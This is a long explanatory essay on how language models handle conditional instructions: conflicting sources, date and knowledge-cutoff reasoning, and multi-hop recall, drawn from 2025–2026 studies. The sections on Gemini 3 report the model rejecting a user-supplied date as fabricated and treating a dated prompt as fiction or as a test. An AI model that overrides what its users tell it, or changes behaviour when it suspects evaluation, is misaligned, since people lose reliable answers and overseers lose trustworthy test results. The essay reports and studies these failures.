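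Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, offer a way to measure the problem in longer texts. An AI model splits a text into individual claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or having no bearing on it. One score is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The other is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents).

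Suppose two documents give 1901 as Armstrong's birth year and one gives 1900. Two documents support the claim "Armstrong was born in 1901" and one contradicts it, so its ratio is 1/3. The claim "sources give 1900 or 1901" has a ratio of 0, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. On ConflictBench, 2,293 test items the researchers assembled from existing datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether documents conflicted over a claim 93% of the time.

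GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B then wrote reports on 100 topics from pages that disagreed. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts changed these shares by less than two percentage points, and the share for Qwen3-32B rose.

These figures may make the reports look worse than they were. If a report states that one book gives 1900 and another 1901, the method may split the sentence into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. The method also treats every document as equally reliable, so a report that rightly dismisses a worthless source scores worse than one that presents it as a serious alternative. The scores suit questions where an answer should report both sides, but they are much less useful when one side is wrong.

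### When the instruction leaves no room for both

The catalogue instruction requires a single letter. If the model uses the newer value or discards a false one, it has one year to compare with 1901. If it reports both 1900 and 1901, it still hasn't settled which letter to give. Without a fallback, the instruction forces the model to choose one year even when a good answer would report both.

Merging sources that disagree can fail when they use different measures. Suppose an instruction tells a model to do one thing if the world's biggest airport is in the United States and another if it is not. Atlanta's airport is the biggest by passenger traffic, but King Fahd in Saudi Arabia is the biggest by land area. The model has to choose a measure or ask which one the user meant.

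The model could also file Armstrong under B and add that some sources give 1900. The note flags the guess, but the model still has to choose, and the note is lost if the reply goes to a program that accepts only a letter. A fallback gives the model an option for disputed dates, such as "If credible sources put the birth on both sides of the cutoff, file the entry under C and list the dates."

An instruction to fall back on C whenever sources disagree about the date would make a musician choose C even if the sources gave 1897 and 1899, both of which lead to A. The model should first test the condition on every credible value and try to settle the conflict only if the results differ.

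### Which source wins

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, put models in nearly the position that the catalogue instruction creates. The models had to choose between two conflicting values by answering A or B, without written reasoning. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed the tables to made-up newspapers, government agencies, private individuals or social media users. They tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of values. For each pair they calculated

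source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources),

and averaged the results over both orders of the tables.

All 13 models favored a value with a named source over one without. Overall, they preferred government agencies most and newspapers second, ahead of individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

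Repetition could overturn this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model switched to the user's value. Repeating the table shifted the models' preference by 30 points on average, although it added no new source. Two identical tables from different users shifted it by 34 points. But when a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's value. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it.

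*ConflictScore* reports a similar mistake with real search results. A model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. When the researchers asked it to reconsider in light of conflicts among its sources, it changed its answer to "chewing gum is illegal" and cited four documents in support.

A model may not choose a fallback option even when the prompt offers one. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was reasonable because the prompts gave no decisive evidence. When the prompts named sources, seven of the 13 models still gave this option an average probability below 4%, and only one gave it more than 50%. Most of these models are small, and none could reason in writing, so larger models may well use a fallback more often.

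The order of the documents also matters. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on 5,781 examples of conflicting documents. The best accuracy was 68.0% when the answer depended on the order of events, 61.5% when some documents contained misinformation, and 44.3% when one line of reasoning was faulty. In summarization tasks, the researchers estimated each document's influence from how much it raised the probability of the model's summary. For Llama 3.1 8B, when the documents described different things with the same name, the first had 69% of the influence, compared with about a third under an equal split. The other models also favored the first document.

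Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models. The classifiers could distinguish conflicting documents from consistent ones fairly well for most types of conflict. They may have partly picked up other differences between the two sets of documents, but the result suggests that a model's internal activity can contain information about a conflict that does not appear in its answer.

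The language of the question has a large effect even on recent frontier models. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took facts that were in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia articles but missing from the English ones, inserted a conflicting version into the English article, and gave the model both articles. To rule out answers from memory, the study used only facts that postdated the model's knowledge cutoff and that the model could not supply without the articles.

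The eight models, which included GPT-5.5, mostly followed the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's version 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in its language than when asked in English. When the researchers swapped the two versions, the effect reversed, and GPT-5.5 gave the English article's version in 76.5% of cases when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language. When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger models found it in the other article whichever language the question was in, so they could read that article. If a French article gives a musician's birth year as 1900 and an English one gives 1901, a model told to file musicians under A or B by birth year may choose A for a user who asks in French and B for one who asks in English.

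### Weighing Armstrong's two dates

Repetition, position and the language of the question are weak evidence of which date is true. A better method is to estimate, for each year, how likely the sources would be to give these dates if that year were correct. Suppose a model has one source for 1900 and one for 1901, no other year is possible, and the two years were equally likely before it saw the sources. The reliability figures below are invented.

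If the sources are equally reliable, each might be right 80% of the time, with independent errors. For 1900 to be true, the first source must be right and the second wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reverse, which 1901 requires, has the same probability. The years remain equally likely, so the model has no reason to prefer A or B. It should use a fallback if it has one, and otherwise ask, or say that its choice is a guess.

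Now let the source for 1900 be Armstrong's own statement, still right 80% of the time, and let the source for 1901 be the baptismal record. A priest or clerk who recorded a baby's baptism could hardly have mistaken a three-week-old for a child of more than a year, so a reliability of 99% seems fair. The remaining 1% allows for a slip of the pen or for an entry about a different child. The probability of 1901 is then

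0.2 × 0.99 / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

B is the right choice, though a short note about the other date would still be useful.

Finally, suppose that the model also finds three jazz histories that give 1900 because their authors relied on Armstrong. If Armstrong was wrong, so are they, and they would give 1900 in either case. They add no evidence, and the probability of 1901 stays at 96%. The same is true of a user who insists on 1900 after reading one of these books. But if the model treats the books as independent sources, each 80% reliable, each one multiplies the odds in favor of 1900 by four:

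| Evidence | Probability of 1901 | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal sources, one for each year | 50% | Fallback, or ask |
| Armstrong's statement and the baptismal record | 96% | B |
| The same, with three copies of Armstrong's date recognized as copies | 96% | B |
| The same, with the three copies mistaken for independent sources | 28% | A |

Three unrecognized copies are therefore enough to outweigh the baptismal record. A citation in one of the books might show where its date came from, but search results often leave out such context. For example, when Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first" came, the short extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that these years referred to different events in the company's history.

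## Instructions that turn on a date

Some conditions become true or false as time passes, unlike fixed facts such as Louis Armstrong's birth year. For example, an online shop might tell its assistant, "if the offer has expired, refuse the discount, otherwise apply it". To choose a branch, the model has to compare the offer's end date with today's date. The end date is often in the prompt. Today's date is not in the model's weights, so the model has to get it from the prompt or a tool, or guess.

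A model that assumes today's date is the latest date in its training data will always guess too early. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. If the model took its cutoff for today's date, it would honor an offer that ended in December 2025, before the preview was released.

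A better guess allows for the delay. Suppose someone uses the model on a random day in the year after its release. An offer that ends on 30 June 2026 has expired on 233 of those 365 days, so P(condition) is about 0.64. Refusing is then the better choice, but it will be wrong more than a third of the time.

### The year a model states and the year its grammar implies

To find out which year models take to be the current one, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, devised two tests. The first never asks for the year. The model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there", and the researchers look at the tense of the next word. If "was" is likely, the model treats 1960 as past. They repeat this for a range of years, add up the probabilities of the past forms ("was" and "were") and of the others ("is", "are" and "will"), and take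 as the implied current year the first year y for which

P(past | y) < P(present or future | y).

The second test has the model state the year directly, in response to ten prompts such as a request for a story about the current year. The model's stated year is the average of its answers.

The tense test worked well on 13 base models (models that have only been through the first stage of training). They were open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, OLMo, Falcon, RedPajama and Llama families. The implied year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data.

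Base models did badly when asked directly for the year. The smaller version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely from prompt to prompt, although its training data ran to 2023. Further training on example conversations, called fine-tuning, made it answer 2023 every time. When the researchers removed all years from the examples, the model settled on 2021. When they added 200 to every year, it answered 2223. The examples therefore largely determine the year a model states, but the tense depends mainly on the first stage of training.

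The two years also seem to come from different parts of the model. In the larger OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, van Adrichem and colleagues could change the predicted tense by replacing a small part of the internal activity at the last token of the year. They found no such part for the stated year, because the tokens and layers that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

### Three ways to change the year

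Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a new target. They used a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the conversation), fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, and weight editing, which changes selected weights directly. For the system prompt they tried every target year from 1900 to 2250, 351 in all. For the other methods they used eight targets between 1988 and 2223. The main results are for OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters:

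| Method | Stated year | Year implied by tense |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt giving the year | Correct for 50.7% of targets | Correct for 1.4% |
| The same, after fine-tuning with such prompts | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all eight targets | Correct for one target, within three years for two more |
| Weight editing aimed at the stated year | Correct for all eight | Stayed at 2020–2023 |
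| Weight editing aimed at the tense | Stayed at 2022–2023 | Within six years for all eight |

No method reliably moved both years. But the 1.7% figure understates how well the system prompt works for realistic updates. Most of the 351 target years were far from any plausible present, and the year implied by the tense stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt gave, so at most 12 targets could have matched. Six did, which is about half of the targets in the range where a real update would fall, though some of those matches may be luck.

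The researchers also tried system prompts on Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest Qwen3.5 model stated the right year for every target, and its tense matched for 53.3% of them. The 9-billion-parameter version also stated every year correctly, but its tense matched for only 1.1%. The largest Gemma 3 model stated the right year for only 29.6% of targets, and its tense matched for 25.6%, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

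### What this means for an expired offer

The study did not test conditional instructions, so it doesn't show how often a model would apply an expired discount. A model deciding whether to apply one might rely on the stated year, on whatever produces the tense, or on neither.

The results for the stated year are fairly encouraging. If the prompt contains today's date and the model writes "today is 5 March 2026 and the offer ended on 28 February 2026" before it chooses, it only has to compare two dates that are already in the text. The tense results are more worrying for a model that answers at once, or for an instruction that never mentions a comparison, such as "if the conference is still to come, offer a ticket". A model that still uses the future tense for 2026 might offer tickets for a conference that is over, though this is a guess about behavior the study did not measure. The study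 also worked in whole years, while an offer can expire from one day to the next.

A model can also have the right date and still compare it wrongly. In January 2026, Landymore asked several assistants whether 2027 was next year (*Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 first answered no, then gave the date as 15 January 2026, worked out that next year would be 2027 and corrected itself. ChatGPT made and corrected the same mistake, while Gemini 3 answered correctly. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, gave the current year as 2026 and next year as 2028. If the shop's assistant has to reply with one word, "apply" or "refuse", it cannot correct itself within its reply.

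### When Gemini 3 rejected the date

A model may also be given the right date and reject it. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected this and dismissed the evidence as fabricated, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's first-stage training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could go online, it accepted the date and apologized.

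Other users had the same problem after the release, even when the date was in the system prompt. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes Gemini 3 Pro editing a newsletter about recent AI news, with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its written reasoning, the model placed this date in the future and treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". A likely reason is that texts written before the cutoff mention late 2025 mostly in forecasts and fiction, so a text set in that period looks like one or the other.

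Such doubts do not always affect the answer. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* tested Gemini 3 Pro with questions about current events. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it called the dates on the search results "red flags" and suggested that the pages were satire. On another question, it took the date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after a lot of extra work.

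When an instruction is conditional, a model's doubt about the date can determine which branch it follows. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user named raoul complained that a Google model mistook a 2026 date in a log for a bug. If the model had been told to send an alert for any error in the log, it would presumably have sent a false alert.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) tested models on 800 prompts that asked them to summarize documents dated 2026. It measured how often a model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year really was 2026, and called this date confusion. Both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed it.

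To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, another model from the Allen Institute. The resulting model also had date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses to these prompts, but not when the responses were the ones Olmo's developers had used, which came from other models. The confusion apparently came from Gemini 3.1 Pro's example responses.

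In 734 of the 10,000 cases, one of the responses mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's in just these cases eliminated the date confusion, but deleting the cases had almost no effect. Google DeepMind does not know exactly why. One possibility is that the remaining responses contained milder signs of the same doubt, and that the model needed examples that treated a recent date as normal to override them.

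Gemini may not be unusual in this. A reader commented under the Google DeepMind post that, in a quick test, Google's open Gemma models showed disbelief about dates, but not much more than Qwen3.5 did.

No published test seems to cover date confusion in Gemini 4 or the other leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether they still have this problem. Developers now know about it and have one way to train it out. But every new model will be used on dates that were still in the future when its training texts were written.

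### Answering as if it were an earlier date

Sometimes a user wants the model to ignore what it knows about the present. For example, an investor who tests a trading strategy on the markets of 2015 needs forecasts that use only what people knew in 2015. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, studied how well models follow such instructions. If τ(f) is the date on which a fact f could first be known, and t is the date that the model should assume, the model may use the fact only if

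τ(f) ≤ t.

"Assume today is 1 May 2015" is therefore a conditional instruction about every fact in the answer. The model should use a fact only if people knew it by then. When asked to describe Twitter, a model that knows Elon Musk bought the company also has to recall that he did so in 2022. Dating each fact is an extra step that isn't stated in the question. A model that accepts the assumed date but skips this step will describe Musk's purchase anyway.

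Ding and colleagues used two tasks. One asked about the outcome of an event while telling the model to assume a date 1, 14 or 30 days before it. They counted a leak when the model gave the true outcome. The other asked for encyclopedia-style texts, which they split into separate claims to find the share that relied on later facts. These are the leak rates:

| Model | 1 day before | 14 days before | 30 days before | Claims in texts |
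|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 81.4% | 65.7% | 62.3% | 23.3% |

The researchers conclude that models struggle most when a fact falls just after the date in the instruction, because leak rates were high when that date was one day before the event. This is plausible, but the first task cannot distinguish a leak from a good forecast. The day before an election or a product launch, a well-informed person can often predict what will happen, and a model that did so would be counted as leaking. Good forecasts could explain part of the steep drop in leak rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when the date was earlier. They explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results poorly,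 because its rate was almost as high a month before the event as the day before.

Models leaked less information from after the cutoff date when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The second instruction leaves the model to work out the rule it should apply to each fact, which the first states directly. Putting the date before the question also worked better than putting it after.

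Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that models react to surface cues and have no stable procedure for checking dates. But the two wordings are not quite equivalent. Someone told to assume that today is a certain date could reasonably read this as background and not realize that later facts are forbidden.

### Training a model to check dates

Fine-tuning on correct answers has limited effect here, because an answer that is right for one assumed date is wrong for another. Ding and colleagues therefore trained the two Qwen2.5 models to judge answers. They gave GPT-5.4 a question, an assumed date and a candidate answer, and it wrote a critique that pointed out any facts from after that date, explained why they were not allowed, and ended with a verdict. The Qwen models learned to produce these critiques. Each question about an event appeared in 12 versions, which combined three dates, two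 wordings and two positions for the date.

After this training, the models answered questions without writing a critique first. Averaged over the two tasks, the leak rate fell by 41.89 percentage points for the smaller model and 37.79 for the larger one. Most of the drop came from the questions about events. On these, the smaller model's average leak rate fell from 76.75% to 0.75%. It was 35.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and 29.5% when the untrained model checked its own answer. In the texts, the smaller model's leak rate fell only from 21.8% to 14.0%.

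The near-perfect result on events may overstate how well the method works. Every outcome in that task came after the assumed date, so a model that declined every question would have had no leaks. A model can also misapply a conditional instruction by withholding a fact that people knew at the time.

The texts are better evidence that the models learned something about dates, because each text had to include earlier facts and leave out later ones. The accuracy of the smaller model's claims rose from 61.7% to 66.2% while its leaks fell. In a further experiment, when the researchers used critiques that checked only whether facts were true, not when they became known, the leak rate in the texts was 22.0%, about the same as before training.

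Dating facts is thus partly a learnable skill. But a model can apply it only to facts whose dates it can recall, and the dates of the most recent events are the hardest to recall.

### Why knowledge is thin near the cutoff

People keep writing about an event for years. When a developer collects training data, an event from ten years earlier has had ten years of articles, books and passing mentions, while one from the previous month has had a few weeks of news. The data may therefore contain hardly any text about a recent event, though it contains plenty on both sides of disputed historical dates.

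Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared in the phrase "In [year]" in OLMo 2's training data. The most common year was 2008 in the first part of the data and 2010 in the second, although the data ran to 2023. An older method, which estimates a model's cutoff from how well the model predicts text, put OLMo 2's cutoff in 2018, about five years too early. The same method was only six months off for the Pythia models, so the gap between a model's nominal cutoff and the period most of its knowledge comes from varies a lot.

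When little of the training data covers a recent event, the model may fail to recall it, since models recall rare facts less reliably than common ones. If the event replaced an older fact, most of the data also still reflects the old one. Suppose a founder ran a company for ten years and a successor took over two months before the cutoff. If one article a month names the current head, 120 articles name the founder and 2 name the successor. With nothing in the context to indicate the date, training would push the probability of the successor's name towards 2/122, or about 1.6%. Given the instruction "if the founder still runs the company, send letter A, otherwise letter B", the model would very probably send A, with high confidence.

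Real coverage is less even than this, because a change of chief executive brings a burst of news. A phrase such as "the new chief executive" can also point the model to the later name, but a user who asks a year later is unlikely to call the successor new.

### Why a model can misjudge its own cutoff

To guard against stale facts, a developer might write "if the event happened after your knowledge cutoff, search, otherwise answer from memory". This condition depends on the model's own cutoff, which the model may not know. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test for locating cutoffs, models may give a cutoff that is too early but also invent events from long after their training ended.

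A model can't read its cutoff directly from its weights. It could infer the date from the latest events it recalls, but this would tend to give too early a date, because its knowledge gradually becomes sparser toward the cutoff. Or it may repeat a date from its fine-tuning examples. The experiments with shifted years show that such examples can make a model state almost any current year, and the same is probably true of a cutoff. If the examples came from an older model, the cutoff it states may be that model's.

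The developer's published cutoff is not a firm limit either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that it may cover only the first stage of training, and that data collected later for fine-tuning can contain newer information. The study describes a model that denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its published cutoff, but a model's knowledge can extend a few months past that date. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* raises the possibility that questions from a physics competition held in July 2025 entered Gemini 3.1 Pro's later training, although the model's stated cutoff was in January.

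Under the search instruction, a model that places its cutoff too early will search for some events it already knows about, which wastes a little time. If it places the cutoff too late, it will answer from memory about events its training data barely covered or missed, and the user will get a guess without being told it is one.

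## Applying the instruction to a remembered fact

Models are often much better at stating a fact than at acting on one they have not stated. Suppose a model must file musicians under A or B, depending on how their birth year compares with 1901. It can recall the year correctly and still choose the wrong letter, because it also has to compare the year with 1901 and convert the result into a letter. If the catalogue accepts only a letter, the model has to finish all these steps before it writes anything.

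### Where a model tests the condition

Thavarasa and Sukumar provide the most detailed look at how a model carries out a conditional instruction. In their main experiment, the model had to output "dog" for numbers above 5 and "cat" for all others. Each prompt gave this rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model completed it with one word. A correct word reveals little about how the model found it. The model might first work out whether the number is greater than 5 and then choose the matching word, or it might get from the rule and the number to a word without a separate test.

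To find out, the researchers used activation patching. As a transformer processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, which the next layer uses as input. The researchers ran a model on one prompt and saved one layer's list for the last token. They then ran the model on a second prompt, replaced the same layer's list for the last token with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. If the answer changes, the copied list must contain information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers' lists contain that information.

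Copying from a prompt with a smaller number should turn "dog" into "cat", but this alone is ambiguous. The layer might carry the fact that the condition is false, or it might already carry the word "cat". The researchers therefore used an original prompt and three altered ones, shown here with 7 and 3 as example numbers:

| Prompt | Word if above 5 / otherwise | Number | Correct word | Original's answer if the copied layer carries the condition | Original's answer if the copied layer carries the word |
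|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | dog / cat | 7 | dog | dog | dog |
| Number changed | dog / cat | 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Words swapped | cat / dog | 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Both changed | cat / dog | 3 | dog | cat | dog |

When only the words are swapped, the condition is still true. A layer that carries "true" would therefore leave the answer as "dog", because the original prompt's rule pairs "true" with "dog". A layer that carries the word would change the answer to "cat". When both the number and the words change, the predictions are reversed.

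In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the activity at layers 20 to 22 from the prompt with swapped words never changed the answer on English prompts. Copying it from the prompt with both changes did so 97–100% of the time, so these layers carry the condition. At layer 23, copying from the prompt with swapped words changed the answer 99% of the time, and copying from the prompt with both changes did so 0% of the time, so by then the activity carried the word. The test seems to happen earlier, at the number's token, around layers 14 and 15. The result then moves to the end of the prompt.

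The researchers tested three models in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, a middle layer met a standard they had set in advance. The standard required that copying that layer from the prompt with swapped words change at most 20% of answers, and that copying it from the prompt with both changes change at least 60%. The exception was Qwen3 8B in Tamil, where the second figure was 57% at the layer the method selected, though another layer passed. In Gemma 3 4B, the pattern also held for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and for other outputs, such as "block" and "allow".

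A list copied from the middle layers of a prompt with the number 3 might contain the digit itself, and later layers would then apply the test. This is unlikely, because activity at the digit's own token no longer affected the answer by layer 20. The researchers did not run a decisive check, which would copy activity between prompts whose rules have different thresholds, so that the same number passes one test and fails the other.

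### No reusable part for choosing the branch

After the model tests the condition, it still has to get from "true" to "dog". If it had a general mechanism for this step, a single pattern of activity might switch it to the other branch, whatever the branches are. Thavarasa and Sukumar searched for such a pattern by training a small adjustment to the model's activity to swap "dog" and "cat". The adjustment worked every time on new prompts with these words, but it changed the answer at most 1.3% of the time when the words were "fox" and "owl".

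To test whether one pair of words was too little to learn a general pattern from, the researchers trained an adjustment in Gemma 3 4B on both "dog" and "cat" and "block" and "allow". It worked for both pairs but still failed for "fox" and "owl". The adjustment for "dog" and "cat" did work almost perfectly when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese and the output words stayed the same. The adjustment therefore seems to be specific to the output words rather than to the branches of the rule they stand for.

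The search covered only fairly simple patterns in one place in each model, so it could have missed a reusable mechanism. If there is none, a monitor that detects whether the model represents a condition as true might still work for many instructions, but a tool that corrects the model's choice of branch might stop working when the catalogue renames its sections from A and B to 1 and 2.

The study analyzed only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly, so it does not show what goes wrong inside a model that makes a wrong-branch error.

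### When the value is not in the prompt

The most important limit of this experiment for the catalogue is that the prompt contained the number, so the model could start testing it in an early layer. Armstrong's birth year may appear only when a late attention layer picks it out, as in the earlier account of recall. The model may then have few layers left to compare the year with 1901 and find the letter.

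This is a guess based on separate studies of different models. No published experiment seems to have repeated the patching with a recalled value, for instance by replacing the number with a musician's name. The evidence on recalled facts comes instead from comparing what models can state with what they can do.

Allen-Zhu and Li made this comparison in 2023 with small models trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could state nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of the university majors. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to make judgments about some of the people and tested them on the rest. For some questions, the models had to make a judgment about a person's month of birth. For others, they had to judge which of two people had the "luckier" major, according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 majors that they had to learn from the examples.

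| Judgment | People in the training examples | Guessing | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Who was born in the later month? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Who has the luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The models needed tens of thousands of examples to reliably sort only 12 months into even and odd without writing the month. With 100 majors they hardly beat guessing, and in a larger experiment 2.5 million examples did not help much. Adding examples in which the major was written out did not help either. A model trained on this mixture got only 55.0% right when it had to answer immediately.

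When the models did write the fact first, nearly all the remaining errors came from writing the wrong fact. If a model writes the right fact with probability r, always judges it correctly, and has an even chance of being right by luck otherwise, its accuracy is

r + (1 − r)/2.

With 10,000 people in the examples, the models wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. The formula then gives 95.5%, close to the 94.2% in the table.

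A model that could recite a full birth date sometimes failed when asked for the year alone. The biographies gave dates in the American order, such as "October 2, 1996", so the model had learned the year as what follows the month and day. A model with this problem would do better to write out the whole date before filing the musician, though only the year matters.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 on about 5,000 people from Wikipedia. It stated their birth dates correctly 99% of the time, but it did worse when it had to say which of two people was born first without writing the dates. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. The researchers suggest that the training data had fewer relevant examples for the narrower range, but the people in that range were also closer in age. Knowing roughly when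 two people were born is enough to order births in 1905 and 1945, but not in 1904 and 1906. Armstrong's entry requires the same precision because his birth year is the cutoff.

### Conditions that need two facts

Some conditions require a model to recall one fact in order to find another. Suppose the instruction is "If the film's director was born before 1950, file it under A, otherwise under B" and the film is *Jaws*. The model must recall that Steven Spielberg directed it, and then recall the year he was born. A model that can recall each fact separately may still fail to combine them.

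Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, measured how often this happens in open models with written reasoning switched off. They built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database. They left out chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct link between the first and last items, and tested each model only on chains for which it could state every fact separately. In another version, they put the facts in the prompt, using invented names so that the model could not rely on its memory, and mixed in 16 similar chains.

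DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron combined two facts every time when the prompt supplied them, but only 37–64% of the time when they had to recall the same kind of facts. With four or more remembered facts, they succeeded at most 12% of the time.

An instruction with two branches would hide part of this failure. Suppose a model always files a film correctly when it joins the two facts, and picks the right branch by luck half the time when it doesn't. By the formula above, a model that joins the facts 37–64% of the time would file about 69–82% of films correctly. A user who spot-checked ten films might find two or three errors and conclude that the model did not know much about those directors.

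Putting the facts in the prompt helps but is not always enough. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of links. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbor of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a point two links away is harder than following a chain, because each point can have several neighbors and the model has to rule out any point linked directly to the start. An instruction such as "if the two companies share a director but neither owns the other" might be similarly hard to follow, even with all the records in the prompt.

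Smaller models may lack the basic skill of combining two facts. Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* reports on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, most of them on a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the other three.

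Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%, and most of the models did little better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of this advantage when the researcher added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Without that text, all the models tested could repeat a year stated directly in the prompt at least 99% of the time. Since all the facts were in the prompt, these results do not concern memory. They show that the ability to join two facts without writing anything out emerges late in training, even under easy conditions.

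The largest commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly. For these scores, Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were given a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after each question. Without it, they scored 17% and 46% on two-hop questions, which fits the earlier finding that filler gives a model useful extra computation.

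Another of Greenblatt's tests is closer to the catalogue instruction. When asked, with filler or repetitions of the question, for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 85.7%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equaled such a sum, their accuracy fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. They were fairly good at calculating with recalled facts but much worse at using the result to recall something else.

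Comparing a birth year with 1901 is one of the easier calculations because the instruction gives the cutoff, so a recent large model can probably file most well-known musicians correctly without writing the year down. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected in 2023 that larger models might still struggle with such judgments, but these results suggest that scale has helped a good deal. The instruction about a film's director is riskier because the model has to recall a person before recalling a year.

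### Why knowing both facts is not enough

One possible explanation is that a model stores its facts in the wrong order across its layers. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it has to identify the spouse and then look up the city, in a single pass through those layers. If the layers that supply the spouse come after those that supply the city, the model identifies the spouse too late to look up the city.

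Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this idea. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models could state both facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but otherwise they did no better than chance. If the layers held facts in random order, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be near 50%. The researchers also forced Llama 3 to learn the marriages in its earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones. It still failed, so the order in which the layers store the facts cannot be the whole explanation.

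The same models could combine new facts that had appeared in the same training document or prompt. They could also often combine a new fact with one from their original training. Something about how fine-tuning stores an isolated fact seems to make that fact hard to use.

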